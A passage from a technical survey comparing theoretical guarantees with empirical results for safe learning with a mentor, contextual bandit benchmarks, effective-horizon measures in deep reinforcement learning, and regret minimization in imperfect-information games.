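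In Kosoy's method, the learner has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing the environment and how a human mentor behaves in it. The learner draws a hypothesis from its current beliefs, much as Thompson sampling does, and picks the best action under it. It takes that action itself only if the mentor might take it under every hypothesis still on the list. Otherwise, it lets the mentor act, and watches.

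The theorem requires a finite number of states and actions, a mentor who never enters a trap, and some minimum probability that the mentor takes the best long-run action. If rewards matter over a horizon of H rounds, regret grows no faster than H^(3/4), and the learner hands over about H^(1/4) choices to the mentor. The learner can end up performing much better than the mentor, who may act nearly at random among the safe actions.

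The bound gets worse quickly as the list grows. With ten hypotheses, two actions and a mentor who takes the best action 10% of the time, it gives no useful guarantee until the horizon reaches about 28 million rounds, even with its unspecified constant set to 1. The method also requires the list to contain the correct hypothesis. If the mentor makes one fatal choice that the learner survives to use as evidence, the learner treats the choice as safe and discards the correct hypothesis.

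Plaut, Zhu and Russell model each action as having some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, without listing possible environments. The learner's goal is to make the product of these probabilities over the whole run nearly as high as the mentor's. A low average risk per round isn't enough, because a risk of one in 10,000 in each of 10,000 rounds leads to catastrophe in 63% of runs. They therefore require the total regret to shrink towards zero as the run gets longer.

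Even with a perfectly safe mentor, a learner that asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds will almost certainly cause a catastrophe in the worst case. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own safe action. Suppose there are 100 million rounds, a million sections and 100,000 questions. The learner has to guess in at least 90% of the sections and guesses wrong in about half of those, which leads to about 45 million wrong actions. Each carries an average risk of about one in four million, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe is only about one in 77,000.

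The positive result needs two main conditions. The first is local generalization, which means that using the mentor's action from one situation in another at distance s adds at most L × s to the risk, for some constant L. The second is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting without catastrophes. The learner follows its best guess at the mentor's policy and asks the mentor at random now and then. It also asks whenever the situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the learner is about to take. If each situation is described by n numbers, regret shrinks roughly as T to the power −1/(2n + 1), and the share of rounds in which the learner asks also goes to zero.

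This result covers only the avoidance of catastrophe. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended it to learners that must also earn reward in environments with traps and no resets. Their regret compares the learner's rewards with those the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, in whatever states the mentor would have reached. If the mentor takes the good door and the learner takes the bad one, the learner's regret is nearly T. Under local generalization and the same kind of condition on the mentor's policy, both regret and the number of questions grow at most as

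T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))

up to logarithms and constants. The proof multiplies the number of mistakes by the harm each can do. In familiar situations, the learner departs from the mentor's choice about T^(1/(2n + 2)) times, and local generalization limits the added risk each time to about T^(−2/(2n + 2)). The total risk of ending up in worse states than the mentor is therefore about T^(−1/(2n + 2)), and such an event costs at most T.

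The exponent is close to 1 unless n is small. Ignoring constants, the learner asks for help in about 3% of a million rounds if one number describes the situation, 53% if ten do, and 93% if a hundred do. With ten numbers, getting the share down to 10% would take 10^22 rounds. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with recorded data could reduce this considerably, and say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

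It also requires the learner to measure exactly how far a situation is from those it has asked about. Detecting unfamiliar inputs reliably is an open problem, and the learner won't ask about an input that wrongly looks familiar. The mentor must be available whenever the learner asks, and must answer before the learner acts. A surgeon in the room can do that, but a remote operator with a delay of several seconds may not be able to.

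In experiments, the help a learner asks for is often rescue from a state it can't leave on its own. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained simulated robots to recognize and avoid these states, such as having pushed an object off the table, and to call for help if they enter one. Their method needed less training data and fewer interventions than earlier ones. But the learner discovers some of these states by entering them, which is acceptable only if someone can undo the mistake.

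## What large comparisons of contextual bandit algorithms found

Most of the failures described so far happened on problems that researchers built to cause them. Several groups have also compared many algorithms on tasks that were not designed to make them fail. In one comparison on more than 500 datasets, the greedy algorithm performed nearly as well as the best one, and the extra exploration that worst-case proofs call for mostly made results worse.

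### An early comparison without contexts

Kuleshov and Precup (2014), in *Algorithms for the multi-armed bandit problem*, compared six algorithms in twelve settings. Each setting had 2, 5, 10 or 50 arms and normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of 0.01, 0.1 or 1. They drew the arms' means at random between 0 and 1 and averaged over 1,000 runs of 1,000 rounds. Softmax, which plays each arm with a probability proportional to e^(average reward/τ), had the lowest regret in nine settings. UCB1-TUNED had the lowest regret in the other three, which had the noisiest rewards and at most ten arms. Neither algorithm came with a regret bound in the form they tested.

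Simple rules do better in short runs. Epsilon-greedy with a constant ε has linear regret, but with ten such arms an ε of 0.01 adds only about 4 to the regret over 1,000 rounds. UCB1's bonus allows for rewards spread over the whole range from 0 to 1, so the algorithm explores far more than necessary when their standard deviation is 0.01.

Tuning also favoured softmax and epsilon-greedy, because Kuleshov and Precup tuned them separately for each setting, while UCB1 has no parameters to tune. With ten arms and a standard deviation of 1, the best value of softmax's temperature, τ, was 0.05. At a standard deviation of 0.1, the same value gave a regret of 20, compared with 8 for the best value. Across their experiments, a badly tuned algorithm had about 20% more regret on average, and sometimes much more.

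They also simulated a trial of two treatments for opioid addiction, using records from a real trial in which 77% of in-patients responded to one drug and 22% to the other. Of 360 simulated patients, an average of 154 recovered under random assignment, 228 under UCB1 and 239 under softmax. With response rates so far apart, using any of the bandit algorithms instead of random assignment mattered far more than which one was used.

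### Classification datasets as bandit problems

Contextual bandits are harder to test, because a live site records rewards only for the articles it showed. Bietti, Agarwal and Langford (2021), in *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*, avoided this problem by using classification datasets, in which every example comes with its correct label. The learner sees an example's features as the context, picks a label as its action, and finds out only whether it was right. The experimenter knows the correct label, so they can score any learner exactly. The study used 516 datasets with one correct label per example, five with several, and three with a graded loss for each label.

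The study concentrated on greedy, epsilon-greedy and three more elaborate methods, all with linear models.

*Practical Contextual Bandits with Regression Oracles* (Foster, Agarwal and colleagues, 2018) introduced RegCB. The algorithm considers every reward predictor whose squared error on past data is close to the smallest achieved. It scores each action by the highest reward that any of these predictors gives, and plays the action with the highest score. With linear predictors, this is the same as LinUCB. Computing the scores exactly would mean refitting the model several times per decision, so Bietti and colleagues approximated them from how much one extra example would shift the current model.

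Cover-NU keeps several policies. The first learns from the observed losses, and each later one gets a bonus for choosing actions that the earlier ones rarely choose. Cover-NU plays each action with a probability proportional to the number of policies that choose it. It omits the uniform exploration of the original method, Cover, which gives every action a small extra probability.

Bagging approximates Thompson sampling. It trains several policies, each on its own random resample of the data, and chooses each action with probability proportional to the number of policies that vote for it. In the variant that did best, the first policy trains on the original data, without resampling.

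### Scoring a win

The score is the progressive validation loss, which is the average cost of the actions a learner takes during one pass through a shuffled dataset of n examples:

PV = (1/n) × Σ c_t(a_t)

Here c_t(a_t) is 0 if the label chosen in round t was right and 1 if it was wrong. Early mistakes count as much as late ones, so the score includes mistakes caused by exploration. For two learners on the same dataset, the difference between their regrets is n times the difference between their scores.

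With losses p_A and p_B, method A wins significantly against method B if

p_B − p_A > 1.645 × √(p_A(1 − p_A)/n + p_B(1 − p_B)/n)

Bietti and colleagues call this rule heuristic. When losses are near 0.2, a method must beat another by about 0.04 to win on 500 examples and by about 0.01 on 10,000. Since 362 of the 516 single-label datasets have at most 1,000 examples, many real differences are too small to count. The researchers then subtracted the number of datasets where a method lost significantly from the number where it won significantly. These net wins show how often one method beats another but not by how much.

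### How tuning changed the ranking

For the first comparison, Bietti and colleagues chose one setting per method by a vote over about 200 datasets and tested it on 322 others. They varied only the learning rate, using the best of nine values for each method on each dataset. For the second, they used all 521 datasets without graded costs and gave each method its best setting on each dataset. The table shows net wins when the learner received −1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

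| Comparison | Fixed settings, 322 datasets | Settings tuned per dataset, 521 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| RegCB over greedy | 9 | 32 |
| RegCB over Cover-NU | 28 | −33 |
| Greedy over Cover-NU | 11 | −88 |
| Greedy over bagging | 48 | −21 |
| Greedy over epsilon-greedy | 53 | 59 |

With fixed settings, RegCB ranked first and greedy second. With tuning, Cover-NU rose from third to first, and greedy fell to fourth. The two rankings cover different datasets, so tuning may not explain the whole change, but the number of settings available to each algorithm probably explains much of it. Greedy had one setting, RegCB three, bagging nine and Cover-NU 18, although epsilon-greedy also had nine and still came last.

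A method with more settings has more chances to fit each dataset, and more chances to score well by luck. If Cover-NU's 18 settings were all exactly as good as greedy and their scores varied independently, the best of the 18 would win significantly on about a third of the datasets, instead of the 5% that the rule allows for chance. The effect in the study must be smaller, because all settings ran on the same examples. Even so, the fixed-setting results are the better guide for a live site, which can't replay the same visitors 18 times and keep the best run.

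Even with fixed settings, the ranking depends on a small number of datasets. On the 317 held-out datasets with one correct label, RegCB did significantly better than greedy on 16 and significantly worse on 6, with no significant difference on the other 295. Greedy did significantly better than Cover-NU, a method that explores, on 39 datasets and significantly worse on 30, about a tenth of the total.

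Greedy's lead over Cover-NU comes entirely from datasets with two labels, which make up 402 of the 516. On the 83 held-out datasets with at least three labels, greedy trailed Cover-NU by 4. With two labels, a wrong answer reveals the right one, so the problem is hardly a bandit problem, although these learners don't use that information.

How the losses are coded also affects the results. The models start by predicting 0 for every action. If 0 stands for a wrong answer, an untried action looks bad. If 0 stands for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, an untried action looks perfect, so even greedy tries it. Greedy still did better with the first coding on 132 datasets and worse on 42, perhaps because learners are often wrong at the start, so predicting a wrong answer is a good first guess. With the second coding and fixed settings, RegCB's lead over greedy grew from 9 to 62, and Cover-NU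 passed greedy by 17.

### The cost of guarding against the worst case

Bietti and colleagues conclude that several common methods explore too much because they are designed to be robust to the worst case. Their clearest evidence comes from a dataset of news articles with 103 topics, where the loss for choosing a wrong topic depends on how far it is from a correct one. Cover, which includes uniform exploration, had an average loss of 0.570, while Cover-NU, which leaves it out, had 0.215, the same as greedy. RegCB had an average loss of 0.408 when it picked at random among all actions that might be best, and 0.225 when it picked the most promising one.

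Even a little random exploration can make a method lose a comparison. On a two-label dataset where greedy is wrong 10% of the time, an ε of 0.02 raises the error rate by 0.8 percentage points, which is enough for a statistically significant loss with 10,000 examples.

"A Contextual Bandit Bake-off" suggests that RegCB does well on large datasets because its regret can grow as slowly as the logarithm of time when the best action is clearly better than the rest. Cover's analysis builds in regret that grows as the square root of time, even on easy problems. Cover-NU did relatively well on small datasets and on those with many features, where RegCB and greedy sometimes struggled to find a good policy.

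The best methods ran outside the conditions of their proofs, so these results don't show that learners with proofs lose to learners without them. Cover-NU leaves out the uniform exploration that the analysis of Cover relies on. RegCB's theorem sets a tolerance for how much worse than the best fit a predictor may be, and the study used a fixed tolerance more than ten thousand times smaller than the theorem's. The method that came first was therefore a nearly greedy version of a learner with a guarantee.

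### Exploration and reusable logs

Companies often want to use a learner's logs to estimate how another policy would have done, and exploration helps with this in a way the scores don't measure. The standard method, inverse propensity scoring, divides each logged reward by the learner's probability of choosing that action, as EXP3 does. The estimate is right on average as long as the learner had some chance of choosing every action the other policy would choose.

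Bietti and colleagues tested how well each learner's logs could be used to estimate the loss of another policy, one that picks labels at random. With K labels, that policy's true loss is 1 − 1/K, so they could measure the error. Greedy, RegCB and Cover-NU produced poor estimates, and epsilon-greedy produced good ones, especially on datasets with at least 10,000 examples. Greedy's estimates are poor because it gives its chosen action a probability of 1. If there are two labels and greedy is right 70% of the time, the random policy's estimated reward is 0.35 instead of the true 0.5, and more data doesn't correct the error.

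Few companies want to evaluate a random policy, and Bietti and colleagues use one only as a stand-in for an arbitrary policy. A policy that mostly agrees with the logged choices is easier to evaluate. But a new policy is most interesting where its choices differ from the old one's, and a greedy policy's logs don't show how those different choices would have turned out. *Designing for the Next Click* (2026), on the layout of an online shop's pages, calls offline comparison of bandit algorithms inherently infeasible for this reason and relies on live trials. This is true when the logged policy never randomizes, but a shop that randomizes a small share of its choices and records the probabilities can compare many policies without a new trial.

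### RegCB's bad instance

The winner of the fixed-setting comparison also has a proven weakness. Foster and colleagues constructed a problem with N equally common contexts and two actions, a good one that always earns 1 − ε and a bad one that always earns 0. The learner has a list of N + 1 predictors, one of which is correct. Each of the others is wrong about a single context, where it predicts 0 for the good action and 1 for the bad one.

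When a context first appears, the predictor that is wrong about it still fits all the data perfectly. That predictor gives the bad action a reward of 1, which is more than the 1 − ε that every predictor gives the good action, so RegCB plays the bad action. It repeats this mistake for every new context. With 10,000 contexts, 10,000 rounds and an ε of 0.1, about 6,300 different contexts appear, and RegCB loses about 5,700 of the 9,000 in reward it could have earned. The best regret guarantee for a list of N + 1 predictors is of the order of √(KT ln(N + 1)), or about 430 here.

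Greedy would lose less than 1 on average here. Every predictor on the list is wrong about at most one context, so following any predictor that fits the data gives the right action almost every time. RegCB's loss comes from its optimism, which protects it on problems where greedy gets stuck.

Foster and colleagues call the instance rather pathological and write that their results show such instances are "not encountered in practice". Those results cover 18 datasets, but eight are noisy copies of eight others, leaving ten distinct problems. Even if none of ten independent problems is bad, the true share of bad problems could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. The ten are also not a random sample of the problems users face.

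Their better argument, beyond the scores, comes from measuring the width of RegCB's confidence intervals in the same experiments. The width is the distance between the highest and lowest plausible reward of an action. On the bad instance, it stays near 1 for every new context. On the real datasets they single out, it shrank roughly as T to the power −1/3 or −1/2, where T is the number of rounds. This checks the mechanism behind the failure, and a user can run the same check on a new problem. But narrow intervals are reassuring only if they contain the true reward. A rival method based on resampling had narrow intervals on one dataset and still did badly.

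The bad instance also depends on the model, because it needs predictors that are wrong about one context and right about all the others. A linear model with a few shared features can't produce such predictors. Foster and colleagues also tested regression trees, which come closer, but the results of Bietti and colleagues for linear models are little evidence about a large neural network. In the latter study, Cover-NU beat RegCB significantly on 18 of the 317 held-out datasets with one correct label. These losses may have a different cause from the failure on the bad instance, but they show that RegCB's exploration works less well than Cover-NU's on some ordinary data.

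### What the datasets leave out

Bietti and colleagues name stationarity as a key limit of their study. They shuffled each dataset, so late examples resemble early ones. On a news site, readers' interests change, and a greedy learner that has stopped choosing an action gets no data showing that readers have started to like it. Exploration is therefore probably more useful in live use than in these tests. Shuffling may also help the greedy learner by supplying a steady mix of contexts, which can lead it to try different actions without deliberate exploration.

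The feedback is simulated as well. It arrives immediately, the set of actions never changes, and a choice has no effect on later examples. In real systems, feedback such as a purchase often arrives days later, rivals may respond, and some mistakes may be impossible to undo. The study used converted datasets because few public records of real contextual bandit problems exist.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

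Newer studies mostly use the same conversion and have not settled how the algorithms rank. *Optimal Regret for Policy Optimization in Contextual Bandits* (2026) compares five methods with regret guarantees on 18 datasets, measuring how close each comes to the performance of a classifier that is given every correct label. RegCB and three newer methods were each closest on four datasets, and the fifth method on two. Most differences were small, and the paper finds no clear winner.

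In *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits*, Girard, Bibaut and colleagues (2025) tested a new method, O2PL, on 100 of these datasets, with up to 5,000 rounds each. O2PL estimates each policy's value from past data and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, so it is pessimistic, unlike UCB, which is optimistic. They counted a win only if the average reward differed by at least 0.02 and the result was consistent across ten random runs.

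| Rival | Datasets where O2PL won | Datasets where O2PL lost |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 43 | 33 |
| Cover-NU | 30 | 34 |
| Bagging | 25 | 20 |
| RegCB | 57 | 4 |

RegCB, the best method with fixed settings in the 2021 study, did worst in the comparison by Girard and colleagues. They ran the competing methods off the shelf and added 1 to all rewards, but RegCB needs to know the range of the losses, and it did best in the 2021 study with a very narrow confidence width. Either difference could explain its poor result, which would make this another case where settings determined the ranking. O2PL tended to beat greedy on larger problems. The number of features times the number of actions averaged 421 where O2PL won and 152 where it lost.

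Several new versions of Thompson sampling also perform best in the papers that introduce them. *BFTS* (2026), which predicts rewards with an ensemble of decision trees, had the lowest average regret on four representative datasets, even though it assumes normally distributed rewards and the rewards in these tests were 0 or 1. It lost to a neural network on images of handwritten digits. *PFN-TS* (2026), which uses a network trained in advance, then beat BFTS on six of eight datasets, and BFTS won the other two. The MagicTelescope and Shuttle datasets appear in both papers and in *A Practical Algorithm for Feature-Rich, Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2026). When researchers reuse a few public datasets this often, some of the progress may come from methods that suit those datasets.

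O2PL is the strongest candidate for combining a guarantee with good scores, because its regret can grow as slowly as the square of the logarithm of time if the policy class is simple and policies that do nearly as well as the best one also make similar choices. But the theorem covers a version that solves a hard optimization problem exactly in every round. On the 100 datasets, Girard and colleagues ran a version that takes a few approximate steps every five rounds, using only the latest 200 interactions. They leave open which practical approximations would keep the guarantee.

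## Do guarantees predict success in deep reinforcement learning and games?

The best methods in the contextual bandit comparisons closely resembled learners with guarantees. In deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network learns to act over many steps, the popular methods differ more from the algorithms theorists have analyzed. Two of the most common are PPO (proximal policy optimization) and DQN (deep Q-network). PPO repeatedly adjusts a network to make it slightly more likely to choose actions that worked out better than expected. DQN trains a network to predict the total reward that follows each action, and usually picks the action with the highest prediction. Both explore by acting partly at random. Theorists have mostly proved bounds for algorithms that explore deliberately, with bonuses like UCB's, and have shown that random exploration can be extremely slow.

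### Why random exploration can take so long

Suppose a player has 50 steps to cross 50 rooms. Each room has three doors, one to the next room and two to a pit where the player stays until the attempt ends. The only reward is a coin for getting through the last room. A player who picks doors at random succeeds about once in 3^50 (7 × 10^23) attempts. A player who remembers and avoids the wrong doors needs at most 101 attempts, because each failure rules out one of the 100 wrong doors.

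Deliberate exploration has this advantage on many problems. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) cites a bound for an algorithm with UCB-style exploration on deterministic problems, where an action always has the same result in the same state. With S states, A actions and episodes of T steps, the algorithm needs at most about S × A × T steps. The rooms and the pit make 51 states, so the bound is 7,650 steps.

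Every algorithm is exponentially slow on some problems. If each sequence of doors led to a different place and only one sequence gave a reward, a learner could only try sequences one after another. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any algorithm, there is a problem with A actions and episodes of T steps on which it needs at least T × (A^T/2 − 1) steps of training to have an even chance of finding an optimal policy. With 50-step episodes and three actions, that is about 2 × 10^25 steps. Yet PPO and DQN both learned to play the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which also has three actions, optimally in fewer than 1.5 million steps of training.

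### 155 problems with exact tables

To find out how Freeway differs from the worst case, Laidlaw and colleagues built BRIDGE, a set of 155 deterministic problems from popular benchmarks: 67 Atari games, 55 levels from Procgen (a collection of computer-generated games) and 33 small grid worlds. Episodes last 10 to 200 steps, and each step offers 3 to 18 actions. A program enumerated every reachable state, up to tens of millions in one problem, and recorded what each action does there. From these tables, the researchers could compute the best possible score and the exact value of each theoretical bound.

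They then ran PPO and DQN for 5 million steps on each problem. PPO found an optimal policy on 95 problems and DQN on 117. The existing bounds did a poor job of explaining which problems were easy. The bound of S × A × T had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the number of steps PPO needed on the problems it solved. (Rank correlation is 1 if two lists are in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated.)

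A different property explained much more. An action's value under random play is the average reward a player would collect by taking that action in a given state and then acting completely at random until the episode ends. Laidlaw and colleagues checked whether a player who always picks the action with the highest such value plays optimally.

| Greedy choice on random play's values | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
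|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 80 | 24 |
| Not optimal | 15 | 36 |

The greedy choice is optimal on 104 of the 155 problems. PPO solved 77% of those and 29% of the others. Predicting that PPO succeeds exactly when the greedy choice is optimal would be correct on 75% of the problems, compared with 61% for always predicting success.

Random play can give misleading estimates of which action is best. Suppose a player can take one coin now or cross a narrow bridge to reach ten coins. Crossing takes ten steps with two options each, and the wrong option means falling off. A random player gets across once in 1,024 attempts on average, so the bridge is worth about 0.01 coins under random play. A player who acts greedily on these values takes the single coin, although the best choice is to cross the bridge for ten.

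In the 50 rooms, by contrast, the greedy choice is optimal because the right door has a higher value under random play than the wrong ones. But in the first room that value is only about 4 × 10^(−24), and a learner can't measure such a small difference. This may explain some of PPO's 24 failures.

### The effective horizon

Laidlaw and colleagues combined both difficulties, misleading values and values too small to measure, into one number based on a simple algorithm called GORP (greedy over random policy). At the first step of an episode, GORP tries every sequence of k actions m times, playing randomly after each sequence. It then fixes the first action of the sequence with the highest average total reward, and repeats the process for each later step.

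GORP has to do this for T steps, with A^k sequences, m repetitions and T steps per episode, which makes

total steps = T² × A^k × m = T² × A^(k + log_A m)

The effective horizon H is the smallest value of k + log_A m for which GORP has at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. The exponent here is H, whereas in the worst-case formula it is the full episode length, T.

On the bridge, k has to be at least 8. After the player starts across and takes seven correct steps, three steps remain. Random play gets all three right one time in eight, so the bridge is worth 1.25 coins on average. With k at 7, it is worth 0.63, less than the coin in hand. In the 50 rooms, k = 1 is enough, but m has to be around 3^49 before a random player is likely to reach the coin even once, so H is about 50.

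Now suppose there is a coin behind every correct door. One trial of each door shows which one is correct, so k and m can both be 1, H is 1, and GORP finds the way through in 7,500 steps. GORP needs the same number of steps if the player receives all the coins at the end of the episode, because it adds up the whole episode's reward. Earlier bounds based on how many steps ahead a learner must look are as large for such delayed rewards as in the worst case.

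Laidlaw and colleagues show that H is at most 10.2 for the first 50 steps of Freeway. That gives a bound of about 180 million steps, which is over a hundred times more than PPO and DQN needed but far closer than 10^25.

The table compares five bounds. The typical error is the factor by which a bound was too high or too low on the median problem that the algorithm solved.

| Bound, in steps | Rank correlation, PPO | Rank correlation, DQN | Typical error, PPO | Typical error, DQN |
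|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 | 0.15 | 72 billion | 55 billion |
| Time for random play to try every action in every state | 0.35 | 0.27 | 6.3 million | 3.9 million |
| Steps ahead that a learner must look | 0.69 | 0.58 | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| UCB-style exploration | 0.26 | 0.31 | 20 | 31 |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 | 31 | 67 |

The bound for UCB-style exploration is closest in size to the measured step counts, but it ranks the problems poorly. It grows with the number of states because a UCB-style algorithm may have to visit them all, while PPO often succeeds without doing so. The effective horizon ranks the problems about as well as PPO's step counts predict DQN's (their correlation is 0.77).

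The effective horizon has a smaller advantage in predicting whether an algorithm will succeed at all within 5 million steps. For PPO, it is right on 86% of the problems, compared with 75% for the best earlier bound. For DQN, it is right on 86% and the best earlier bound on 85%, while always predicting success would be right on 75%. Laidlaw and colleagues chose each cut-off between success and failure to fit the same 155 problems, which somewhat inflates the bounds' accuracy.

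The theorem about T² × A^H steps applies to GORP. Laidlaw and colleagues proved similar results for two algorithms that resemble PPO and DQN more closely, but not for PPO and DQN themselves. So a team that trains a robot with PPO gets no guarantee from the effective horizon, and can't easily get a forecast either. Computing H normally requires the complete table of states, and a team with that table could compute the optimal policy without PPO.

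The effective horizon is more useful for understanding which changes make a problem easier. Engineers often add intermediate rewards, such as a coin behind every correct door, or start training from a policy trained on human play. Three of the four earlier bounds ignore rewards, so they don't account for the benefit of intermediate rewards. The effective horizon depends on both the rewards and the starting policy.

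### Adding randomness

In a deterministic problem, a learner can succeed by memorizing a list of actions, so its success is little evidence of how it would do in problems where the same action can have different results. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, therefore repeated the study with a 25% chance at every step that the game repeats the previous action instead of the one the player chose.

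GORP depends on returning to exactly the same state many times, which a random environment rarely allows. The new algorithm, SQIRL, instead trains a neural network on episodes of random play to predict the reward that follows each action in each state, including states absent from its training data. SQIRL then uses these predictions to look a few steps ahead. The number of steps SQIRL needs provably grows exponentially only with a version of the effective horizon. The proof assumes that the network predicts accurately in situations like those in its training data, which holds for simple models and is commonly observed, but not proven, for the networks people train in practice.

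| Algorithm | Problems solved, out of 155 |
|---|---|
| PPO | 96 |
| DQN | 76 |
| SQIRL | 69 |
| GORP | 26 |

SQIRL solved 85% of the problems that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of those that both failed on. Its step counts correlated more closely with PPO's (rank correlation 0.83) than DQN's did (0.48). This is good evidence that PPO and DQN succeed where random play followed by a little planning would be enough. But the researchers tuned SQIRL separately on every problem, trying five values of k and looking for the smallest m that worked. The comparison shows which problems SQIRL can solve, and the researchers don't offer SQIRL as a practical replacement for PPO.

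### A later test with different inputs

The effective horizon describes a problem's rules and rewards, but a later study found that how the problem looks to the learner also matters a great deal. In *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025) trained DQN on many versions of four kinds of problem: grid worlds, a frozen lake with holes, and simplified versions of Freeway and the brick-breaking game Breakout. They trained it on each version twice, once with images as input and once with a list of numbers describing the state, such as the positions of the cars in Freeway. The effective horizon is the same for both inputs.

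DQN had more regret with the list of numbers than with images in the large games, Freeway and Breakout, but less in the small grid worlds.

Conserva and colleagues then tried to predict DQN's regret with a linear formula that combined the effective horizon, the gaps between good and bad actions, the diameter (how long it takes to get from one state to another), the kind of problem and the kind of input. Across all problems, it explained only 9% of the variation in regret. Separate formulas for each kind of input explained 30% with images and 60% with lists of numbers. The formula explained the most variation, 96%, on the frozen lake, which has fewer than 100 states. For Freeway, only the kind of input had a statistically significant effect.

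This doesn't directly contradict the correlation of 0.81 on BRIDGE. Laidlaw and colleagues ranked solved problems by how many steps they took, while Conserva and colleagues fitted straight lines to total regret, including that of runs that never succeeded. Conserva and colleagues also had only four kinds of problem and did not report how well the effective horizon does on its own. Their results still show that measures like these can't replace a trial run with the network and inputs a team plans to use.

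Other measures based on random play have done no better. *Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks* (Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra, 2026) tested two that estimate difficulty from the scores of 10,000 networks with random weights. One rated a robot arm with two joints as easier to control than an arm with one joint. The other rated tasks with a reward only at the target as easier than tasks that reward every bit of progress. Both orderings reverse what robotics and earlier experiments had established.

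### Why two no-regret learners approach an equilibrium

In games, low regret has a direct practical meaning. Suppose two players repeatedly play a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Write x_t and y_t for their strategies in round t, and u(x, y) for the first player's average winnings. After T rounds, the players' regrets are

R₁ = max over x of Σ u(x, y_t) − Σ u(x_t, y_t)

R₂ = Σ u(x_t, y_t) − min over y of Σ u(x_t, y)

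The sum of what actually happened, Σ u(x_t, y_t), appears once with each sign, so it disappears when the two regrets are added. Facing each of an opponent's past strategies in turn is also equivalent to facing their average T times. Writing x̄ and ȳ for the average strategies, this gives

(R₁ + R₂) / (2T) = ½ × [max over x of u(x, ȳ) − min over y of u(x̄, y)]

The right-hand side is the exploitability of the average strategies, the average amount a perfectly prepared opponent would win per game against them if it played each side half of the time. If both players have a regret of 100 after 10,000 rounds, exploitability is 0.01. If both are no-regret learners, exploitability shrinks towards zero, and strategies with zero exploitability form a Nash equilibrium.

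The step in which the actual winnings cancel requires payoffs that always add up to zero, and it does not work for games with three players or with shared interests. The result also applies only to the averages. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who notices many rocks shifts to paper, the opponent answers with scissors, and the two can cycle forever. Either player may be easy to beat at any moment, even though each has played every option about a third of the time over the whole run.

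### Counterfactual regret minimization

A learner can't treat each complete strategy for a card game as an arm because there are too many. Leduc poker, a small test game with six cards, has 936 information states, or situations a player can tell apart from what they have seen. A player has at least two options in each, so there are more than 10^281 complete strategies.

Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues introduced in 2007, runs a separate learner at every information state. After each round of play, each learner computes how much more the player would have won by taking each available action there, weighted by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices lead to that state. The player's own choices don't affect this weight, so learners also improve at states the player currently avoids. With this weighting, low regret at every information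 state guarantees low regret in the whole game, so CFR's average strategies approach an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games.

The usual rule for turning regrets into choices is regret matching. The player chooses each action with a probability proportional to its total regret so far, ignoring actions with negative totals. If the totals are −3 for folding, 2 for calling and 6 for raising, the player calls 25% of the time, raises 75% and never folds.

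The theorem limits how badly CFR can do but does not establish which guaranteed method is fastest. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, ran several such methods for 512 iterations on board games with hidden moves. One was fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly chooses the best response to the opponent's average strategy so far. It also converges to an equilibrium, but on three of the four games its exploitability was 6 to 18 times that of CFR. A version of CFR that gradually discounts old regrets was better than ordinary CFR by a further factor of 25 or more.

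### Seven thousand training runs

These methods keep a table with an entry for every information state and work through the whole game in every iteration. For larger games, researchers have replaced the table with neural networks that learn from sampled games. Most of this work starts from a method with a guarantee, because ordinary policy-gradient methods such as PPO have no guarantee in games and can cycle through strategies without converging when they train against themselves.

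Rudolph and colleagues suspected that PPO performs better than its reputation suggests. Earlier studies had mostly measured exact exploitability in tiny games such as Leduc poker, and had compared algorithms in larger games by having them play each other. Such matches are hard to interpret when algorithm A can beat B, B can beat C and C can beat A. The researchers wrote software that computes exact exploitability for five games with about 6 to 27 million information states each, usually in 30 to 90 seconds. One was Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player. The other four were versions of tic-tac-toe and the board game Hex in which players can't see each other's moves.

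They compared seven algorithms:

- NFSP, a neural version of fictitious play
- PSRO, which builds up a collection of strategies, each trained to beat a mixture of the earlier ones
- ESCHER, a neural version of CFR
- R-NaD, which adds a penalty that is designed to make the current strategy converge, so that no average is necessary
- PPO and two other ordinary policy-gradient methods, PPG and MMD

The researchers tried 50 combinations of settings for each algorithm on every game, with three random seeds and 10 million steps per run. They then reran the five best combinations for each algorithm and game with ten new seeds, so that lucky runs in the search would not affect the final comparison. In total, they tested 350 combinations in 7,000 runs.

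The three ordinary policy-gradient methods did best and were about equally good. ESCHER did much worse on every game. PSRO did well only in some runs on one version of Hex. NFSP and R-NaD sometimes came close to the policy-gradient methods but usually had higher exploitability. Direct matches between the algorithms gave a similar ranking.

The algorithms that started from a convergence theorem were more exploitable than those without one, even though exploitability is the worst-case measure that the theorems are about.

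PPO seems to have been held back in earlier work by setting the entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for staying unpredictable, too low. The best values in these games were between 0.05 and 0.2, while seven widely used software libraries set it between 0 and 0.01. A value that works in a single-player video game leaves a policy too predictable against an opponent.

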